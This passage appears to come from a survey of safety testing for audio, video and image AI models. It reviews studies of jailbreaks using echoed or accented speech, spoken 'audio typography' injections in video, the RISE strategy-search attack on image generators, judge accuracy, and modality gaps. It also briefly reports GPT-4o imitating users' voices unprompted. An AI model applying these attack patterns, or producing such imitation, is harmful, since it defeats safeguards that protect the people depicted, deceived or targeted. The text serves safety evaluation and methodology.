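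Two people listened to 25 recordings with overlapping speech and 25 with background sounds. They noticed the harmful part 98% of the time in the first set and 96% in the second, so the models were missing things that people could hear. However, the sample is small, and one listener was an author of the paper.

SALMONN-Guard is a version of the open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B retrained on about 10,000 recordings, most of them harmful. It takes in the sound and the typed question together, and refuses harmful requests before they reach the main model. Overall, 11.32% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 66.75% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. On conversations, the guard's rate was 14.08%, but only 2.15% of its answers were harmful and the rest of the 14.08% were misunderstandings. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of about 20% for the guard, which doesn't match the paper's own results.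 The paper also lists 717 conversations and 1,364 background-sound recordings, but its overall rates only add up if those two numbers are swapped.

It probably helped that the guard had been trained on the same three kinds of mixture, although the harmful requests came from different collections. The guard also did well against two older kinds of audio attack that it hadn't been trained on, which succeeded 0% and 3% of the time. It raised no false alarms on the harmless control set, but audio from a noisy place, such as a museum full of school groups, would be a harder test.

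### Echoes, accents and languages

Some attacks change only how the words of a request sound. In *Beyond Text* (2025), Kumar, Jena and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI turned forbidden requests into synthetic speech, then altered its speed, pitch or volume, added an echo, or combined several changes. They played 1,140 recordings to three closed models and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers.

Changes of this kind made little difference to requests about common harms such as hate speech and illegal weapons, where most success rates stayed below 10%. They made a larger difference to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. On GPT-4o-Audio, these requests succeeded 25.0% of the time in plain synthetic speech and 74.0% of the time in speech with an echo. Each rate comes from about 100 recordings, so chance can't explain the gap. The rates for sexual exploitation of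 children are less certain because each comes from about 30 recordings. Speeding up or slowing down the speech gave a success rate of 63.3% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 19 out of 30.

Kumar and colleagues also contrast the 74% with a 0% success rate for typed requests on GPT-4o. That comparison is unreliable because they sent the typed requests to an August 2024 version and the spoken ones to a separate audio version from October. The comparison between plain and altered speech is better because it uses a single model. The researchers conclude that safeguards respond to patterns of sound rather than to the meaning of the request. Alternatively, the model may have learned to refuse requests in clean speech, while its training included few examples with echo. Both explanations would call for similar repairs.

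In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) asked whether language and accent matter too. They chose five open models that had refused nearly everything on an earlier test and gave them 520 harmful requests in six languages. In English, typed requests succeeded 2.38% of the time and spoken ones 2.02%. In German, the rates were 3.92% and 12.31%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that refusals carry over to clean speech, at least in languages with plenty of training data. But one setting of reverberation, the blur of sound reflecting off surfaces, raised the average success rate to 17.62% in English and 41.58% in German.

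Roh and colleagues report an average jailbreak success rate of 2.54% for "natural" accents and 11.42% for "synthetic" ones, but all the voices were computer-generated. The natural accents came from voices trained on accented English, such as Kenyan or Australian. The synthetic ones came from voices built for another language, such as Korean or Arabic, reading English text. The two groups have no accent in common, so the gap may reflect the accents, the quality of the voices or both. It also nearly vanished with reverberation, where the rates were 35.39% and 34.74%. These results don't show that people with some accents would find it easier to jailbreak a model than people with others.

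*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes checking that the model understood each request before scoring its answer, a sensible precaution against counting a confused answer as a safe one. The paper also uses a single neutral American voice throughout, which makes text and speech easier to compare but means the test can't find problems with other accents. A tester who wants to compare text with speech and also test other accents needs two sets of recordings.

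### When speech contradicts the picture

A video gives a model both pictures and sound as evidence about the same events, and a tester can find out which the model relies on by making them conflict. People have long fooled image models with misleading written labels, such as one that reads "horse" on a photograph of a cat. Chen and Ghadiyaram (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning*, tested a spoken version of this attack, which they call audio typography. They mixed a synthetic voice stating a wrong answer into a video's soundtrack, left the picture unchanged and asked the model a question about the video.

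The attack succeeds if the model gives that particular wrong answer. Models sometimes choose it anyway, so the rate without an attack matters. For the 1,585 multiple-choice questions in a test called WorldSense, Chen and Ghadiyaram also tried putting the same wrong answer in the typed prompt and on the screen:

| Model | No attack | Spoken | On screen | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 17.67% | 60.57% | 73.22% | 76.90% |
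| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.53% | 43.41% | 56.72% | 53.82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.03% | 32.18% | 41.01% | 46.56% |

Speech unrelated to the question barely changed the answers, so the voice wasn't simply distracting the models. Misleading speech didn't always work either. In another test, the question was about an object visible in the video and the voice named a different object, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the wrong answer only 0.15% of the time. The WorldSense questions are harder, and the voice said "The answer is" before naming one of the options. That is closer to a prompt injection than to misleading evidence, which may be why it worked so much better.

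On-screen text was a more effective attack than speech in all twelve of the study's comparisons, which covered four models and three sets of questions, although Ghadiyaram (2026) suggests in *When speech lies to the camera*, an article about the study, that speech may be more potent than written labels. Speech is harder to notice, however. In a listening test with sixteen people, the quietest version of the voice went unnoticed in 77.3% of ratings, yet it still raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B slightly, from 18.3% to 21.9%. A voice loud enough for everyone to notice raised the rate to 54.7%.

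Chen and Ghadiyaram also had the voice name one wrong object and the on-screen text another. When the question was about the picture, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B followed the text 57.59% of the time and the voice 20.51%. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely followed either, but when the question was about the sound, it chose the voice's answer slightly more often. There is no general rule about which channel a model will follow, so testers have to check each model and each kind of question.

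The attack can be used against content moderation. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B flagged only 26.16% of harmful videos without the attack, and 8.04% when a voice said the video was safe and healthy. It also flagged fewer harmless videos, so the voice made the model more likely to answer "harmless" whatever the video showed. In a simulated choice between robot tasks, a voice naming a different task misled the same model in 50 of 200 trials, and adding matching text to the camera image raised this to 140.

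PandaGPT, an older model, hardly reacted to the planted speech on WorldSense, which Chen and Ghadiyaram attribute to its poor understanding of speech. Making a model actually resist misleading speech is harder. Training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on videos with such speech lowered the attack's success rate only from 60.6% to 52.0%, and instructing the model to ignore the speech lowered it only to 58.8%.

### Real voices, listeners and live conversation

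Nearly all the voices in these experiments are synthetic, because only a synthesiser can change a speaker's age and keep everything else the same. To check whether this affected the results, Wang and colleagues replaced some synthetic recordings with recordings of people reading the same scripts. Models responded appropriately to emotion 5.5% of the time with synthetic voices and 8.5% with human ones. With a child in the background, the rates were 19.2% and 21.6%. Synthetic speech therefore does not fully explain the failures.

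Quality checks can introduce their own bias. Wang and colleagues discarded any recording that a speech recogniser transcribed badly, which removed 9.2% of the clips in African English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, but at most 5.3% for any variety of Chinese. A model may also misunderstand speech that a recogniser transcribes badly, so the filter tends to remove the clips most useful for testing accents. Recruiting speakers of each accent would help, but it costs far more than generating voices.

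Listening is also slow, because a person can skim a written answer in seconds but has to hear a recording at roughly its own speed. Roh and colleagues produced 102,720 audio files. At five seconds each, one person would need more than 140 hours to hear them all once. Wang and colleagues had three people review 200 of their 26,372 items, less than 1%.

Models don't yet judge responses well when the right one depends on the emotion in a voice. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tested models as judges of such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 53.1% of the time when it rated one response at a time, barely better than chance, and 74.3% of the time when it compared two. A tester can use a model to judge the words of an answer and save human listeners for cases that depend on the voice.

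All these experiments also use finished recordings, whereas people interrupt each other in conversation. A user might cut off a refusal, or add the harmful part of a request after the model has started to answer. A filter that waits for the whole request would make the conversation very slow, but one that checks each piece as it arrives may not flag any of them. Testing this requires a person, or a program that can talk and listen at the same time. The tester should record exactly when each side spoke, because the same words can produce a different result if the interruption comes a second later.

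## Testing models that generate images and speech

A generated picture or voice can do harm as soon as it reaches an audience, whereas the harm from an explanation of how to force a lock depends on what somebody does with it. A sexual image of a real woman can humiliate her even if everybody knows it is fake, and a phone call in a cloned voice may take only a minute to persuade a father that his son is in jail. Testers have to judge the picture or recording itself, so somebody usually has to look or listen.

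Suppose the museum app can put visitors into paintings. One visitor uploads a photo of himself and asks to appear as a Roman emperor. Another photographs a stranger in the gallery and asks the app to make her the nude in the painting behind her. An artist's model might willingly request the same picture of herself, so a judge can't tell from the image alone whether it breaks a rule. The judge also needs to know who the woman is and whether she agreed.

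### Consent and other missing context

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) covers a model that generates video with sound. At launch, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and any image upload that showed a photorealistic person. These restrictions avoid the question of consent, but they give testers something definite to check, namely whether a photo of a real person gets through. OpenAI called unauthorised use of someone's likeness "highly context dependent". It also added visible watermarks and hidden records of origin to the videos, which help people check later whether a video is real but do little for the person shown in it.

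Testers can also supply the context and see whether the model uses it. Malwarebytes, a security company, reports that xAI's Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in one test. Five days later it did so for 29 of 43, even when the reporters running the test told it that the subjects had not consented, so missing context can't excuse the result.

Sometimes a model produces harmful images from a request that contains no sign of harm. Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, describes how the security firm Mindgard slightly altered a popular joke prompt that named no subject, and ChatGPT responded with gory and sexualised pictures. A filter on requests has nothing harmful to detect in such a prompt, so any protection has to come from the model's training or from a check on the finished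 picture.

False news photographs raise a different problem, because a judge may need to know whether the event shown happened. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* (2026) reports that OpenAI's image tools blocked all 240 plainly worded requests for false political scenes, but that up to 86% got through when they were disguised.

Image generators can also draw text, which might reveal dangerous knowledge. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test for this. OpenAI gave its image models biology and cybersecurity questions made for language models, told them to draw a picture containing their working and a final answer, and graded the answer in the picture. Neither of the two models in the release reached the level OpenAI calls "High" in either field.

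### Filters before and after the picture

In ChatGPT Images 2.5, as in DALL-E 3, a language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, the monitor, checks any text and pictures that go into the generator, and then checks the finished picture. A developer can count what each check caught.

OpenAI published such a count for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0. Graders found that 685 of 3,112 generated images broke the rules. The image checks caught 598 of them and the prompt checks caught another 60, which left 27 that a user would have seen. Those 27 were 3.9% of the violations and 0.9% of all the images.

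In the service's "Thinking" mode, the safeguards missed 58 of 464 violations, or 12.5%. They did much worse in this mode, but users were about equally safe because it produced so few violations. OpenAI had to rerun the prompts to collect enough of them, and only 0.8% of all the mode's images were violations that would have reached a user. A tester who can measure both the miss rate and the share of all images that are missed violations should report both.

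### How RISE searches for failures

OpenAI's counts depend on graders recognising violations. The most detailed recent study of how well automatic judges do this is *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), from the security company White Circle. *RISE* tested image generators from OpenAI and Google with a program that searches for attacks, and people checked the results.

Like TreeTeaming, RISE searches for general strategies instead of rewording one forbidden request until it gets through. It works in a loop:

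1. A language model writes or revises a strategy.
2. The same model, a public one whose refusals somebody has removed, applies the strategy to a short description of a scene and writes a prompt.
3. The image generator receives the prompt three times, and a judge scores each picture it produces from 0 to 1.
4. The program uses the scores to choose which strategies to revise next.

After 2,500 calls to the generator, the program stops revising its strategies, keeps the five best and makes another 1,500 calls with them. In a smaller experiment on the researchers' own machines, revising individual prompts instead of strategies lowered the success rate from 3.67% to 0.9%. The researchers are keeping the strategies, the prompts and the unsafe pictures private.

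A prompt counts as a success if at least one of its three pictures breaks the rules. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) describes the study's highest rate as 13% of attempts, but it is 13% of prompts. Since a successful prompt may produce only one picture that breaks the rules, the share of pictures that do so could be as low as 4.4%.

### How far people agree

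Kharlapenko and colleagues sorted about 1,300 pictures by hand into three categories: no violation or a weak one, borderline, and explicit. Only explicit pictures counted as successes. The annotators came from the research team and had no detailed rules or examples to follow. Labels from outside annotators would have been more convincing, since the team had an interest in the result.

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by luck:

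κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 0 means that people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.24 means that they agree 62% of the time.

The table shows agreement by category and how well the study's main automatic judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed on pictures from DALL-E 3. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that the judge flags.

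| Category | Agreement between people (κ) | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.46–0.57 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Self-injury | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Suicide | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Hate | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

The range for nudity covers several image generators. People agreed less about the other categories, where a red liquid might be blood or paint depending on the context. They disagreed so much about hate that the judge's precision of 0.47 in that category is partly due to uncertain labels and not just to the judge's mistakes. Kharlapenko and colleagues sensibly compare attack methods on nudity alone.

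### Judges that miss violations or invent them

Earlier studies mostly used small, specialised programs as judges. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran several of them on 64 labelled pictures from GPT-Image-2, an OpenAI model. People had marked 21 as explicit violations and 43 as acceptable or borderline. The study gives precision and recall, from which the approximate counts follow:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Violations caught (of 21) | Other pictures flagged (of 43) |
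|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.71 | 15 | 7 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.63 | 0.57 | 12 | 7 |
| NudeNet | 0.71 | 0.24 | 5 | 2 |
| InternVL2 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 20 | about 40 |

NudeNet, a nudity detector, was usually right when it flagged a picture but missed three-quarters of the violations. InternVL2 caught nearly all of them, but only because it flagged almost every picture. The sample is small, and NudeNet's precision was calculated from only seven flagged pictures. Still, the same pattern appeared on DALL-E 3, where NudeNet caught 8% of the violations and InternVL2 caught 79%, but only 35% of the pictures InternVL2 flagged were violations.

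Newer general-purpose models don't always make better judges. On a larger set of 582 pictures, GPT-4.1 refused to assess 242, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or returned an error on 261. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly all the pictures but caught only 30% of the violations at the cut-off the researchers used. A tester who counts refusals as "no violation" will make the image generator look safer than it is.

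When a picture needed a score of 0.7 to count, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.84 on this set. Raising this cut-off to 0.8 increased precision to 0.95 but cut recall to 0.39. Anyone reporting a success rate should state the cut-off, because the same pictures can give very different rates at different cut-offs.

### From flagged pictures to a true rate

With precision and recall, a tester can estimate how many violations there really were. The violations that the judge caught are the flagged pictures multiplied by precision. They are also all the violations multiplied by recall. Setting the two equal gives:

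true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision ÷ recall

Suppose Gemini flags 5% of the pictures from GPT-Image-2. The true rate is then about 5% × 0.68 ÷ 0.71, or 4.8%, because Gemini's false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. On the same pictures, NudeNet would flag about 4.8% × 0.24 ÷ 0.71, or 1.6%. A reader who took NudeNet's flagged rate as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of three.

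This calculation assumes that precision is the same in the test as in the labelled sample, but precision depends on how common violations are. Gemini's precision as a judge was 0.87 on pictures from Leonardo.ai, a less restrictive service, and 0.51 on pictures from Google's Nano Banana Pro. Its recall was almost the same on both, at 0.76 and 0.73, and the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 13% of the acceptable pictures in each sample. Its precision was lower on the Nano Banana Pro pictures because only 16% of them were violations, compared with 53% of the Leonardo.ai pictures, so there were far more acceptable pictures to wrongly flag.

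If only 5% of the pictures were violations and the judge made errors at those rates, fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. Its precision may be better in a real attack, because most attempts end in a block or a plainly innocent picture, whereas the researchers' main labelled set included extra pictures with high scores. The safest course is to have people check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged pictures from the test in question. The unflagged sample is needed to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

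### What RISE found

The next table gives the results for nudity. "Confirmed" means that people agreed with Gemini that a picture was an explicit violation.

| Image generator | Confirmed while searching | Flagged with the best strategies | Confirmed with the best strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 5.16% | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 5.06% | 3.27% |

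The study's headline rate of 13% comes from DALL-E 3, which dates from 2023, while the much newer GPT-Image-2 failed a quarter as often. Human reviewers rejected nearly half of the DALL-E 3 prompts that Gemini had flagged. Because RISE uses Gemini's scores to decide which strategies to keep, it could easily have learned to produce pictures that Gemini wrongly flags. Human review removes those false successes but doesn't recover violations that Gemini missed, so the confirmed rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

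For the other categories, the researchers mostly estimated violation rates by multiplying the flagged rate by precision instead of reviewing every flagged picture. The estimates were 47.0% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2 and 19.1% for graphic violence on GPT-Image-2. Nudity results are therefore a poor guide to how well a generator's safeguards work overall. The self-injury figure is probably too low, because the calculation doesn't account for violations that Gemini missed, which made up 42% of those in the labelled sample.

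### Older attacks, scored again

Earlier papers had reported much higher success rates against DALL-E 3, including 31.33% for RPG-RT and 85.71% for FGPI. Kharlapenko and colleagues rebuilt these and other methods, scored the images with the kind of judge each method normally uses, and then scored them again with Gemini.

The rebuilt FGPI attacked a lightly filtered generator on the researchers' own machines. The kind of judge FGPI normally uses counted 55 of 75 prompts as successes, while Gemini counted 5. RPG-RT attacked DALL-E 3, and NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes. Gemini found three violations in 990 calls to the generator, reported as 0.3%. Comparing 17 of 33 with 0.3% exaggerates the drop, because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts calls. The three violations came from at most three of the 33 prompts, or 9%.

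A bad judge also weakens an attack trained on its scores. An attack trained on NudeNet's scores gets better at producing whatever NudeNet flags. When the researchers used Gemini's scores to train a third method, called Curiosity, its success rate on the lightly filtered generator rose from 0% to 13.0%. The rate fell back to 0% when they made the filter stricter without changing the generator. An attack's success against a weakly guarded model is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform against a well-guarded one.

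Three more methods, SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt, succeeded 92–100% of the time when the researchers reran them on the older open models they were designed for. On DALL-E 3, all three scored 0%, both with their own judges and with human judges. The main reason for this drop must be DALL-E 3's stronger defences rather than the choice of judge.

Kharlapenko and colleagues say that success rates previously reported at up to roughly 30% fell to near zero in their tests. But the definition of success also became stricter, DALL-E 3's safeguards may have improved, and some methods had no public code or starting prompts, so the rebuilt versions may be weaker than the originals. The study gives good reason to distrust the old figures as a guide to current services, but it doesn't show that they were wrong when the earlier researchers measured them.

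### Newer models that failed more often

OpenAI and Google released new image models after the study, and White Circle tested them in the same way. EURweb, citing the website Startup Fortune, reports the results, which were published in October 2026. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed on 20.7% of attacks, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed on 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. The figures for the older models match the human-confirmed rates in the original study, so the new figures are probably human-confirmed too.

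According to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, White Circle suggests two explanations. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or the developers may have put more effort into capabilities than into safeguards. No direct evidence supports either explanation yet. A developer could investigate by comparing how many forbidden pictures the old and new models generate before filtering, and how many of those the filters catch.

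In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, 1.04% of attempts with Flare on sexual-content prompts ended in an unsafe picture that a user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for the previous version. OpenAI says the difference isn't statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would mean two unsafe pictures for Flare and four for the previous version.

Both results can be correct, because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts with automatic labels, while RISE adapts its attacks to each model. The retest is more relevant to determined misuse, but it needs repeating. Each run of RISE may find better or worse strategies by luck, and EURweb gives neither the number of prompts nor the number of runs.

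Dmitrii Kharlapenko, the study's first author, told the press that tests of image generators still have no agreed minimum standards, as Infobae reports.

### Cloned voices

With speech, harmless words can also be harmful if spoken in the wrong voice. If the museum app uses a visitor's own voice to announce that the café closes at five, something has gone wrong, even though the transcript is the same as it would be in the app's usual voice.

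GPT-4o's imitation of its users' voices was a fault of this kind. Ahmad and colleagues list it among the new risks that outside red teamers discovered. Testing only with requests to impersonate somebody would have missed it. Speaker identification is a separate risk, in which a user plays a recording and asks the model who is talking. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests.

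Unintended imitation is hard to measure because it may be rare. A tester who hears no imitation in 300 independent conversations can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day could have nearly 10,000 imitations a day. Software can compare the voice in each reply with the model's official voice, but as with image judges, most of its flags can be false when real cases are rare. If one reply in 10,000 were an imitation and the software wrongly flagged 1% of the others, there would be about 100 false alarms for every real case, and somebody would have to listen to them all.

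### How OpenAI tests live speech

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes safeguards for GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, so users can interrupt it. The safeguards check the conversation as it happens and can interrupt the model, play a spoken warning or end the call. Scoring each test only as a success or failure suits this design badly, because the user may hear part of a reply before a safeguard cuts in. If it cuts in after ten seconds, a tester should record what the model said in that time.

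OpenAI tested the model on recordings that users had agreed to share and on synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. It compared GPT-Live-1 with its previous voice model, on a scale where 1 is the best score:

| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, new model | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
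| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

Emotional reliance means a user's unhealthy dependence on the model. In this category, the new model did better than the old one on synthetic speech but worse on real recordings, though the second difference wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI notes that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, with persistent users. A tester using only synthetic speech would have seen no sign of a possible problem.

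The comparison probably favours the new model. OpenAI built the tests around cases that the old model had handled badly, and almost any other model would tend to do better on those. According to the card, OpenAI transcribed the real recordings before it generated and scored the responses. A judge that reads only a transcript can't detect a reply in the user's voice.

OpenAI relied on its red teamers to test voices, which they did in several languages and without the surrounding filters. They first tested a version with no safety training, then did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. Their tests included impersonation, speaker identification, child-like voices and distorted sound. Sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm needed the most work, while the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation. That would be a clear improvement on GPT-4o, but the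 system card gives no failure rate or number of attempts for either, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly they were tested.

Generated video needs checks on both pictures and sound. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* describes checking several frames of each video along with a transcript of its speech. A tester should therefore include videos in which forbidden content appears only briefly, and others in which a real person's voice says harmless words.

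### What testers have to see

Reviewing generated images and speech can harm the people who do it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT* reports that some of the pictures left Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the altered joke prompt, "shaken, and in tears". One showed a frightened young woman, tied up and gagged. His colleagues thought that further tests might produce worse material, and Mindgard decided to stop. This one case doesn't show how common such distress is, but it does show that the risk to testers can affect the results, because nobody knows what the remaining tests would have found.

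Kharlapenko and colleagues warned their annotators about the content and let them skip pictures. This is humane, but if people skip the worst pictures, the labelled set will contain too few of them. An automatic judge can reduce the number of pictures people have to see, but a larger share of those will be unpleasant. In the labelled sample, about two-thirds of the GPT-Image-2 pictures that Gemini flagged were explicit violations. Blurring the pictures, shortening shifts and letting annotators stop whenever they choose would be sensible, though these measures make the work slower and more expensive.

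Testers can study what people ask image models for without generating any images. The European non-profit AI Forensics put fake image-editing tools, designed never to produce an image, on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, the tools received more than 1,000 requests in seven days. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress somebody. Nearly 7% involved children, and the law often forbids even testers to generate sexual images of children. The experiment couldn't show which requests a working model would have refused.

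## Comparing text, image and audio attacks fairly

FigStep's requests succeeded more often in a picture than in typed text, and people often conclude from results like this that images and sound make a model easier to break. The argument has three steps. Developers do most of their safety training with typed requests. What a model learns from typed requests carries over only partly to pictures and speech. The same request should therefore succeed more often as a picture or a recording. The difference is the modality gap:

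modality gap = success rate of the picture or sound version − success rate of the typed version

A positive gap supports the claim, as long as the two versions are the same request. Three early models in the FigStep study had gaps of 32, 60 and 82 percentage points. But in the VoxSafeBench study, Gemini 3 Pro refused more harmful requests in clean speech than in typed text, which is the opposite of what the argument implies.

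The first step requires evidence about what developers trained their models on, which developers of closed models rarely publish. The best substitute is the amount of published research on each modality. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes audio safety as less explored than text and vision, but a gap in published research doesn't show what data any particular model was trained on.

The second step requires leaving a modality out of the safety training and then testing the model on it. *OmniGuard* (2025) reports such an experiment on a filter that labels content as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained it on three of four modalities (text, images, video and audio) and tested it on the fourth. On a scale that combines precision and recall into one score out of 100, the filter averaged 79.4 on modalities left out of training and 81.8 on those included, so nearly all of its performance carried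 over. Audio scores were poor either way, at 65.1 when the training left audio out and 64.6 when it didn't, so a lack of audio examples can't explain them. A chatbot's refusals may carry over less well, because a chatbot has to refuse harmful requests as well as recognise harmful content.

Most experiments try to test the third step. Testing it requires requests with the same meaning in both modalities, the same number of tries, a judge that is equally accurate on both sets of answers, and a model that can read or hear the request.

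### Appen's matched pairs

Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, tested the claim with human attackers and raters. Both researchers work at Appen, which supplies data and human ratings to AI developers. A team of 26 red teamers wrote 363 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a typed version and one with an image, both using the same tactic, such as role play. The researchers sent every prompt to four models. Then 17 raters, who didn't know which model had answered or which kind of prompt it had received, scored the 2,904 answers from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). Each answer got about 16 ratings.

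Success rates ranged from 11% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% on Mistral's Pixtral 12B. The typed prompts succeeded 35% of the time and the prompts with images 31%, although Van Doren and Ford had expected images to help the attacker.

| Model | Typed only | With an image | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 8% | −22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 7% | −7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 64% | 61% | −3 |
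| Qwen VL Plus | 32% | 45% | +13 |

The overall advantage for typed prompts comes from GPT-4o. The other three models average about 37% for typed prompts and 38% for prompts with images.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, a follow-up study from Appen, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), helps explain GPT-4o's result. Raters had marked which answers were stock refusals, such as "I can't help with that". The study's statistical model puts the chance of a stock refusal from GPT-4o at 83% when the prompt included an image and 40% when it didn't. A stock refusal scores 1 for harm, the same as a helpful and harmless answer. GPT-4o may therefore have tended to refuse prompts with images in general, without being especially good at recognising harmful images. Testing harmless prompts with images would have settled this, but all 726 prompts were attacks.

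The pairs also match less closely than they seem. In one pair, the text version names a singer and asks for her home address, while the image version shows her photo and asks for the address of the person in it. A model that can't recognise her face, or has learned not to identify people, won't answer the image version even if it would give out the address of someone named in text.

In 211 of the 363 prompts with images, the red teamers typed the harmful text and added a harmless picture, so text safeguards could still check the harmful words. Only 89 prompts put the text inside the picture, and another 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. If the argument is right, a gap should appear in these last two groups. The three methods didn't differ significantly in success, but the study is better evidence about whether adding a picture helps an attacker than about whether safeguards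 miss a request placed inside one.

### The same prompts on newer models

Ford and colleagues sent the same 726 prompts to the successors of the four models, bringing the total across the two studies to 82,256 ratings. The modality gap almost disappeared on three of the new models. Attacks succeeded 27% of the time with images and 26% without on GPT-5, 19% and 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 35% and 33% on Qwen Omni. On Pixtral Large, typed prompts succeeded more often than prompts with images, at 60% compared with 50%.

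The paper's main finding is that attack success rates changed between model generations, which it calls alignment drift. The overall rate rose by 8 percentage points for the GPT models and 10 for the Claude models, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen. The increase for the GPT models came from prompts with images, whose success rate rose from 9% to 27%, while the rate for typed prompts fell from 30% to 26%.

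Whether GPT-5 is really less safe than GPT-4o depends on what counts as harm. The published counts of ratings fit the reported success rates only if a score of 2 counts as a success, and the scale defines 2 as "minor, negligible impact". A score of 3 means noticeable harm. The counts also allow a calculation with 3 as the threshold:

| Older and newer model | Rated 2 or higher | Rated 3 or higher |
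|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19.2%, 26.6% | 15.2%, 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7%, 19.1% | 5.7%, 8.2% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62.4%, 54.9% | 53.4%, 43.4% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 38.6%, 33.9% | 30.9%, 26.9% |

With the stricter threshold, GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o, and Claude's rise shrinks to 2.5 points. The other two families improve on both measures.

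The raters changed as well. Appen used 17 people for the older models and 12 for the newer ones, and the analysis covers 29 participants, so apparently nobody rated both generations. If the second group gave scores of 2 more readily, the newer models would look worse even if their answers were no more harmful. Asking the new raters to score a sample of the old answers would have been an easy way to check.

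Refusals changed even more than harm scores. Stock refusals fell from 62.8% of the ratings for GPT-4o to 0.4% for GPT-5. GPT-5 nearly always wrote a reply, and most were harmless, but replying gives a model more chances to include something a rater will score as a 2. This probably explains much of the rise for prompts with images, where GPT-4o had refused the most.

Ford and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low harm scores to high refusal rates, but their own counts don't support this. Stock refusals made up only 12.9% of the ratings for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 1.4% (119 of 8,712) for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models mostly gave harmless answers that weren't stock refusals. The paper also gives inconsistent success rates for GPT-4o, with 6.7% with images and 4.3% without in one passage, but 9% and 30% in the detailed results. The detailed results are more believable because they agree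 with the first study.

### OpenRT and the choice of attacks

A much larger set of attacks seems at first to suggest the opposite. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) presents a program that can run 37 known attacks on many models. The paper claims there is a "critical modality gap", in which pictures get past safeguards built for text and break models that resist typed jailbreaks.

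Their results for ten multimodal models cover nine attacks that use images and 26 that use only text. The averages below are fresh arithmetic on the published rate for each attack:

| Model | Average of image attacks | Average of text attacks | Best image attack | Best text attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.9% | 25.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 74.0% |

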